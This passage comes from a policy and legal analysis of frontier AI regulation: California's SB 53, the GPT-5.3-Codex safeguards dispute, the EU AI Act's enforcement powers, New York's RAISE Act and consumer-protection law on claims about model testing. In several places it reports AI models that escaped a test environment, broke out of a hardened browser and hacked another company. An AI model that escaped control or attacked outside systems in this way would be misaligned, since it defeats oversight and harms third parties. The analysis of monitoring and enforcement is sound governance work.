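where G is the gain from the earlier release, p is the probability that the state eventually obtains a penalty, n is the number of violations and F is the fine for each. Say there is a one-in-two chance that somebody notices the omission, a one-in-three chance that the Attorney General then sues, and a 60% chance that the court agrees. Multiplying these gives p = 10%, so the expected cost of one violation is at most $100,000.

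Suppose that the new model adds 5% to annual revenue and that a week's delay loses a week of that extra revenue. The table compares a developer just over the revenue threshold with one earning $20 billion a year, roughly the rate Gallagher reports for Anthropic in early 2026.

| | $500 million a year | $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing a week early | About $480,000 | About $19.2 million |
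| Expected fine for one violation, if p = 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Value of p at which one maximum fine cancels the gain | 48% | None, since even a certain fine is too small |
| Violations needed to cancel the gain, if p = 10% | 5 | 193 |

The probabilities and the 5% are invented. The calculation also counts revenue instead of profit and ignores customers who would buy a week later. But even if a fine for one violation were certain, it would deter the larger company only if the gain were at most about one-nineteenth of the estimate.

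Much therefore depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 doesn't specify. Running a model for 30 days without a required safeguard might be one violation or thirty. A federal draft bill from June 2026 was clearer, allowing penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and it also required audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Under that bill, the same 30 days could bring a $30 million penalty, enough to deter the larger company in the example if p were above 64%.

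Besides the fine, a company that a court finds broke its own safety rules could lose customers, and the evidence could help other people sue. The state can raise p by getting better at detecting violations. In 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

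### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in cybersecurity, a level OpenAI had not applied to any earlier model. OpenAI wasn't sure the model was that capable, but chose to be cautious because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks.

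A table in the Preparedness Framework sets out the risks and safeguards for each capability level. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment". It doesn't mention autonomy. In the risks column, OpenAI warns that a model that can get around OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk if it also has "a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

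OpenAI said in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and might suggest that every model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards when OpenAI's staff used it. The company said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this in future versions of the framework. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but it also had no robust test for it and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests AI agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer.

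The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" and that its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed what the proxy tests indicated (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model.

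OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The column of dangers gives the reason for the safeguard, and that reason doesn't fit a model that can't act alone for long. Another table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any category. That entry would be partly redundant if a High cyber rating were enough by itself.

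But the column that lists the safeguards contains no such condition. The framework also includes "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have argued in a safeguards report that the model had little autonomy, rather than using that argument to avoid writing the report.

The critics' reading also predates the dispute. In April 2025 AI Lab Watch listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, though it added "probably". According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project's side, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler later concluded that the language was not ambiguous. The critics seem to have the better reading, but AI Lab Watch's "probably" makes it harder to call OpenAI's reading unreasonable.

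The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI itself said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular of whether models can plan and carry out attacks in several stages.

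OpenAI treated its uncertainty about long-range autonomy differently from its uncertainty about hacking. It gave the model a High cyber rating because it could not rule out that level of ability, but it did not require the extra safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. If it had applied the same cautious rule to autonomy, it would have needed much stronger evidence to omit the safeguards, even on its own reading of the framework.

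OpenAI was unusually frank about those safeguards in the system card. It monitored its staff's use of the model asynchronously, so it could not step in to stop harm, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the critics were right about the text, much of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own disclosure. A less candid developer would have been harder to accuse. An outsider still could not tell whether OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale", which the table does not define.

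The Attorney General's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public ruling has settled the matter. The same safeguard came up again in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the models' risk level, but promised a technical report.

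OpenAI later began monitoring all uses of its Astra model as an agent, including during training, with a security team that can interrupt dangerous activity. This is much closer to what the critics asked for in February. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in November, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, not a claim for SB 53's penalties.

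### Who settles what a framework means?

SB 53 gives no special status to the Safety Advisory Group's reading of the Preparedness Framework. If the Attorney General sued for a penalty, a judge would have to decide what the framework required, and the law provides no rule for interpreting a company's own document.

The judge could side with the critics by borrowing from contract law, where courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. OpenAI could reply that courts expect a law that imposes penalties to give fair notice of what it forbids. That defence would be rather weak, because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it at any time.

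American courts sometimes defer to a government agency's reading of its own regulation, and OpenAI might also claim similar deference. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court limited this deference to genuinely ambiguous rules and to readings that reflect the agency's considered judgement. An interpretation that OpenAI stated on the day it released the model would have trouble meeting that test. Courts also defer to agencies partly because Congress has given them a public task, and OpenAI has no such task from any legislature.

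It is also unclear which document the state can enforce. If OpenAI had already designated a separate SB 53 framework by February, the company could argue that breaching the Preparedness Framework did not break the law. The Attorney General could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them. The ban on misleading statements would apply whichever document counted. In its reply to Fortune, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the Preparedness Framework but did not dispute that it was the relevant document.

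OpenAI could not easily have amended its framework through the note, because SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish "the modified frontier AI framework" with a justification. The law lets a system card serve as the transparency report but has no equivalent provision for amendments. OpenAI presented the note as an explanation of what the text had always meant, so by its account no amendment was needed. If the note did change the rule, and the change was made on the day of release, OpenAI had until 7 March to publish the new version.

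The 30-day period makes it hard to catch a developer that changes a rule to suit a model it has already released. The developer could claim it had amended the framework internally the day before the release. The Attorney General could demand the internal documents, but readers of the public text couldn't tell which version had applied on the release date. SB 53 has no procedure for settling such questions before a release.

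### Could the First Amendment limit SB 53?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. States can usually require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. Requirements to express an opinion usually face a much stricter test.

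A California law required large social media platforms to report to the Attorney General whether and how their rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they enforced those rules. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on controversial subjects. The court reached this conclusion even though the state called this transparency and the platforms could choose their own rules. California settled the case in 2025 and gave up the disputed provisions.

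AI developers could use this ruling against SB 53, which also makes companies describe policies they are free to choose. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), from the same court, may be even more useful to them. That case concerned a law that made online businesses report on how their services might harm children, and the court objected that the state was making them give opinions about potential harm.

However, SB 53 requires a developer to disclose information about the dangers of its own product, not about which political or social views it will publish. The release date and the results of completed tests are facts. A conclusion that a model poses little catastrophic risk is more of a judgement, and a developer might object to adopting the state's definition of catastrophe. California could answer that a developer summarizing its own assessment isn't forced to express any view it doesn't already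 hold. California's argument seems stronger, though a court could treat the basic facts and risk assessments differently.

The ban on misleading statements is probably safer, since it doesn't require anyone to speak. SB 53 provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest should remain in force where possible. If a court removed only the duty to publish frameworks, large developers might still have to write and comply with them, and the Attorney General could enforce them even though the public couldn't read them.

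Developers can also challenge transparency laws on trade secret grounds. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 over a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports xAI's claim that the law is unconstitutional and destroys trade secrets. The trade secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which expressly lets developers redact trade secrets.

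### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some broadband funding for states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, as AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported.

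An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Federal Trade Commission argued in a policy statement proposed in July that existing federal rules already override some state AI laws, but a policy statement isn't a statute either. The privacy group EPIC disputes that the president or the commission can override state laws. Legal pressure can still weaken a state law without a ruling. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought over it.

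The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, is a more direct threat to SB 53. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what SB 53 regulates, although the word "new" might protect existing duties. The bill would more clearly stop California from adding an audit duty.

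That version is less likely to pass now that Democrats have won both chambers in November, and the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. Stricter federal rules could still override parts of SB 53, but developers would then have to disclose more.

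SB 53's framework duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it does not fall on small businesses. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued at a panel in Washington on 1 December that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for such businesses, which is a reasonable objection to many state AI laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports that Alan Butler, EPIC's director, thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the time they spoke, so SB 53 remains in force.

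### California's November 2026 proposals

California may replace much of the self-set system. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that state agencies had prepared with outside experts. Under these, the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards for AI developers (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). A company could no longer comply with the law merely by following an undemanding framework of its own.

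Licensed auditors would turn these standards into test procedures and assess models throughout their development. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would also give regulators unredacted findings. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports the experts' suggestion that the state might assign auditors to developers, so that the companies don't choose their own. It also reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

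The proposals would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to report more kinds of incidents. At present, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, or if it meets another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers might therefore not have to report an AI agent that escaped a test and broke into another company's computers.

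SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines after a violation. A law could also let state officials order a developer to shut down a model immediately in an emergency, and let the developer challenge the order in court afterwards.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

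## What do European and New York law add?

The European Union's AI Act lets a regulator see and test far more than California's SB 53 does. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand a developer's test records, obtain the model and run its own evaluations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to SB 53, but it creates an office that can write rules. In both places, developers still write most of their own safety frameworks.

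### Which models does the AI Act cover?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model and offers it in the EU. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's rules but not California's.

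Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse the model). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. A developer that wrote an undemanding framework and tested very little might comply with SB 53 but would probably break Article 55.

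EU rules also specify some of the risks that developers must assess. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation among them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but it must still assess harmful manipulation for the EU.

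### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't explain what an adequate evaluation looks like. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the part on systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter promises to write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The company chooses its own risk tiers (the Code's term for thresholds) and decides which safeguards each tier requires. Each amendment needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. At least once a year, the company must also assess whether it has followed the framework and record any instances where it has not. METR (2025) published a template with a heading for each item the Code requires, but a company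 can fill in every heading and still set its tiers too high.

Breaking a company's own framework has a less direct legal effect in the EU than in California, where it is itself a violation of SB 53. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate models and reduce risks, and following the Code is one way to show compliance. A company that ignores its framework loses much of that evidence, but the Commission would still have to find a breach of the Act to fine it for the underlying conduct.

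According to Kroet (2025), about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, while Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The European Commission's list of signatories now includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. The company must still show the Commission that it meets Article 55 by other adequate means, and the Commission has suggested that it compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. Meta could therefore use a different testing method, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that the method was good enough.

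Signing a code protects providers less than some descriptions suggest. The Act attaches a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company complies, to formal European technical standards. It says only that providers may "rely on" a code until such standards exist. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless writes that signatories enjoy the presumption. Signing may still offer real protection, because under the *Dansk Rørindustri* judgment companies can sometimes hold the Commission to what it has told them they may rely on.

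### What a model report must contain

By the time a signatory places a model on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The Code allows a short delay if the company supplies an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The full report must include:

- a description of the model's abilities, training, versions and expected uses, and of how the company intends it to behave;
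- a detailed argument that the remaining risks are acceptable, the safety margin, and the conditions under which the argument would fail;
- the results of each relevant evaluation, with the tasks, scoring and elicitation methods, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs;
- the safeguards and security measures in place;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason why there were none.

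A reader of a system card can rarely check how testers graded individual answers. The samples let the AI Office do so, but five are too few to find uncommon errors. If a fraction f of the answers have the wrong grade, the chance of seeing at least one among n random samples from a large test is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the grades were wrong, five samples would reveal an error only 41% of the time, and the AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. If 1% were wrong, it would need 299. The Code lets the Office ask for more samples, but the company draws them, so a dishonest company could pick out the good answers.

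The report also covers elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods and to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A developer that gave its model one attempt at each hacking task, when attackers could make a hundred, would have trouble meeting that standard.

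Signatories normally need outside evaluators as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A company can go without them if its model is comparable in safety to one already shown to be safe, or if it couldn't secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception is open to abuse, because a company could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. But the company would have to justify the lack of outside evaluators in its model report, so the AI Office could ask what terms it had offered.

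Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A company could give evaluators three days with the public version and call that appropriate. The AI Office could disagree, but probably only after the evaluators had finished.

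### The Commission's powers

The Commission can use four powers against a provider, whether or not it signed the Code.

| Article | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, directly or through independent experts | The information must have been insufficient, or there must be a systemic risk to investigate |
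| 93 | Request safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and has a right to be heard |

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the Commission can request access to a model through an API (a connection that lets software query the model) or by other means, including source code. With that access, a regulator can repeat a developer's test and compare the scores. SB 53 does not give California's Attorney General a similar right.

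The power to order changes has gaps. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict or recall a model without that express condition, but a recall would be a disproportionate response to a badly written test report, and a fine would fit better.

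Article 93 also lets the Commission issue a decision that binds a provider to safeguards it offered during talks with the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to competition cases, in which companies offer commitments to end an investigation without a finding of wrongdoing. The provision covers promises to reduce risk, so it is doubtful that a promise to publish test scores would qualify.

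The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare gives a lower limit of 1% for companies that refuse information or access, but the European Commission's text of *Article 101* applies the 3% limit to those refusals too. A misleading answer to a request for information is a separate ground for a fine. If the AI Office doubts a claim in a model report, it can therefore ask the company about it under Article 91 and fine the company for a misleading answer, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

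These fines could deter large developers much more than SB 53's. The developer in the earlier example earned $20 billion a year and gained about $19.2 million by skipping a test. Its maximum EU fine would be $600 million, so a 3.2% chance of paying that much would cancel the gain. The Commission would probably impose much less for one missing test, because it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

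The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. They postponed rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain products used in sensitive fields, to December 2027 or August 2028, but didn't change the start date for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply, but only for models marketed before 2 August 2025.

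The amendment created an odd difference between the AI Office's powers over models and its powers over products built on them. When the Office investigates a product, such as a chatbot, whose provider also built the underlying model, it can now enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. Articles 91 to 93 give it no equivalent power when it investigates the model alone.

### First use of the powers in 2026

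The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, monitoring and independent external evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

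The Commission didn't name the companies that received its requests. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that some providers received no request because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission. Even if the list were public, then, a company's absence from it wouldn't show that the AI Office was satisfied with its testing.

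On 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped control, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. The Commission also declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). This matters because a model report is due when a company places a model on the EU market, and some of the most dangerous models may be used only internally.

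By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes these replies as covering safety and security, but Mondaq gives the same figure for the training data requests, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about their evaluations. The requests did not establish a breach or impose a penalty.

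Further action may be slow and largely private. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue may fix a weak test faster than a court case would. But an outsider can't tell whether the AI Office found nothing wrong, is still negotiating, or has accepted a poor explanation.

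### A full report for the regulator and a summary for the public

Signatories must disclose much less to the public than to the AI Office. They have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A model report summary must describe the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level. Signatories can remove material whose publication would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they don't need to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

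There is a good case for telling a regulator more than the public. The AI Office could ask OpenAI for the transcripts, the number of attempts and the name of the hardened browser that Astra broke out of, without exposing unrepaired flaws to attackers. It could also check whether security was the real reason for leaving the name out of the public post, just as the US Supreme Court did for the missing charges in *Vitarelli*. A company that knows its full report will stay confidential may also be more willing to include embarrassing results.

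In the earlier case, a developer runs a test of harmful requests five times and publishes only the best result, say a 95% refusal rate when the other runs gave 82% to 88%. A member of the public with access to the same model and requests could repeat the test and find a lower rate. But the developer could reply that it had since updated the model or used different settings. If it kept the requests secret, the public couldn't repeat the test.

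The AI Office could demand the records of every run and evaluate the model itself. If the developer hid the other four runs when asked, it would risk a fine for giving misleading information. But the AI Office would have to suspect something first, and the 95% figure would look normal on its own. An outside evaluator could find the discrepancy sooner by running the same test before release, if the developer gave it the right version of the model and enough time.

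The Act entitles businesses that build products on a model to information about the model's abilities and limits, which they can compare with how it performs in their own products. If a hospital software company finds that a model invents drug doses far more often than its documentation suggests, the company can complain formally to the Commission. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the general complaint tool doesn't cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so an ordinary reader who spots a false safety claim can't use it.

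When disclosure is confidential, the public depends on the regulator's skill and willingness to act. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts assists the AI Office, and the Digital Omnibus requires that the Office receive adequate resources, but only within the ordinary budget process. The amendment also requires the Office to publish its decisions on AI products under its supervision. Article 101 does not require the Commission to publish fines on model providers, only to inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

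California and EU law partly make up for each other's gaps. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, even if the Code would excuse them from publishing one. The Commission's AI Office can check that summary against the full model report for contradictions. But the Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the Commission may not be free to share the evidence with California's Attorney General, who could sue over the misleading statement.

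### New York's RAISE Act

New York's original bill proposed a similar division between public and regulator. The public would have seen a redacted safety protocol, while the state's Attorney General could have read the full text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they brought the law into line with California's.

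According to the law firm Davis Polk, the final act requires all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state, and requires large ones to also write, publish and follow a safety framework. As under SB 53, developers choose their own tests and thresholds. The main difference is that they must report an incident within 72 hours of identifying it, compared with 15 days in California.

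New York's most important addition is a new office in its Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office can write rules. California had no agency with clear authority to settle the GPT-5.3-Codex question in advance. New York's office may be able to define vague terms or require more informative reports before a dispute arises, although its rules must stay within the act. If it writes few rules, the two states' laws will work in much the same way.

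The office will also receive regular filings. The amendments add reporting and registration requirements, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). These requirements should make it easier than under SB 53 to establish who the law covers. However, registration does not verify test scores, and the act does not clearly give the office a power equivalent to the AI Office's power to obtain a model and test it.

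The Attorney General can sue large developers that fail to meet their reporting duties or make false statements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that private parties can't sue under the act. Legislators had originally set the limits at $10 million and $30 million. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* also lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures.

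The higher limit for repeat violations helps only a little. With the same invented 10% chance of a penalty, the developer earning $20 billion would need 65 violations before the expected fines cancelled its gain, compared with 193 in California. The daily penalty is weaker still. A developer that refused to file for a year would owe $365,000, less than the $480,000 that the smallest large developer gained from releasing one week early.

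The act is law, but developers don't have to comply with it yet. Congress could still override it before or after January, just as it could override SB 53.

| Regime | Who writes the standard? | Who interprets it? | Who sees the evidence? | Who can punish a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer writes its framework, but the Act requires evaluations and the Code sets minimum contents for signatories | The AI Office first, and the EU's Court of Justice if a provider challenges a fine | The AI Office gets signatories' full reports and can test models; the public gets a summary at most | The Commission, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the power to restrict or recall a model |
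| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The developer, within the act and any rules from the new office | The new office through its rules, and the courts | The public sees frameworks and transparency reports; the office also receives filings and incident reports | The Attorney General, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California | The developer, on subjects listed in SB 53 | The courts, if the Attorney General sues | The public sees frameworks and transparency reports; the Office of Emergency Services also receives confidential summaries and incident reports | The Attorney General, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

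## Can consumer protection law reach what developers say about their testing?

Laws such as SB 53 and the AI Act apply to a small number of developers and a limited set of risks, while consumer protection law applies to almost every business and to most of what it tells customers. Consumer protection law doesn't usually require a developer to publish anything about its testing, but anything the developer does publish must not mislead. The main federal law is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the states have similar laws. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law on 16 November 2026 over how it tested its models and what it had said about those tests.

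### When is a statement about testing deceptive?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal act, said in a 1983 policy statement that a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The Unfair Competition Law works in much the same way. When the Attorney General sues, he must show that a statement is likely to deceive members of the public, but not that anyone relied on it or lost money.

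A true statement can be deceptive if it leaves out something that would change its meaning. If the developer that published only the best of its five test runs writes that "the model refused 95% of harmful requests in our test", the sentence is accurate for one run. But a hospital choosing a model would assume that 95% was the normal result, when the other four runs all gave lower figures. If the developer had said nothing about the test, it would usually have deceived nobody. However, California courts sometimes require a seller to disclose a safety hazard in its product even if the seller has said nothing about the hazard.

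How easily the state can challenge a sentence depends on what kind of statement it is. These four are invented:

| Kind of statement | Sentence in a system card | What would make it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Present or past fact | "We gave the released model 2,000 harmful requests, and it refused 95% of them." | The figure is wrong, or it comes from another version or the best of several runs |
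| Promise | "We will publish this score for every future version." | The developer never meant to do so, or has already stopped |
| Opinion | "We believe the model adds little to the risk of cyberattacks." | The developer doesn't believe it, or knows undisclosed facts that undermine it |
| Puffery | "This is our most thoughtful approach to safety yet." | Almost nothing, because no fact would prove it false |

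The government's strongest cases are against claims of fact. The FTC treats an objective claim as implying that the company had a reasonable basis for it. In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text.

A Texas settlement from September 2024 is closer to the subject of system cards. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The state's Attorney General alleged this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed that if it advertised such figures again, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or hire an independent auditor. Texas therefore obtained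 a disclosure rule for AI test results without a statute requiring one.

Even an honest company would struggle to support a rate that low. If severe errors occur in a fraction p of summaries, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen summaries is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/100,000, this chance falls to 5% only when n reaches about 300,000. A company would have to check that many summaries and find no severe errors before it could claim the rate with 95% confidence.

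Promises are harder to challenge, because a company that sincerely makes a promise and later changes its mind hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The state can win if the company never intended to keep the promise, or if it left the promise on its website after it stopped keeping it, which misleads readers about what the company is doing now.

Adding "we believe" to a sentence gives a developer some protection, because the law doesn't normally treat a sincere opinion as deceptive just because it turns out to be wrong. But readers may reasonably assume that the developer knows of nothing that seriously contradicts its opinion. If the developer's security team had just reported that the model could break into hospital networks, "we believe the model adds little to the risk" would be misleading even if the chief executive sincerely disagreed with the team.

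The line between fact and puffery depends on context. OpenAI's description of Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" gives no figure, but it compares two products on something testers can measure. A court could reasonably treat it as a factual claim if the new model was no better than the old one. The description would help the state much less if the model had improved by three percentage points.

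Deception law also limits a developer's power to interpret its own text. Under the FTC's policy statement, if reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. OpenAI defended itself in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by explaining what it had meant, but a court in a deception case would ask what readers had understood.

### Nike's factories and Gateway's privacy policy

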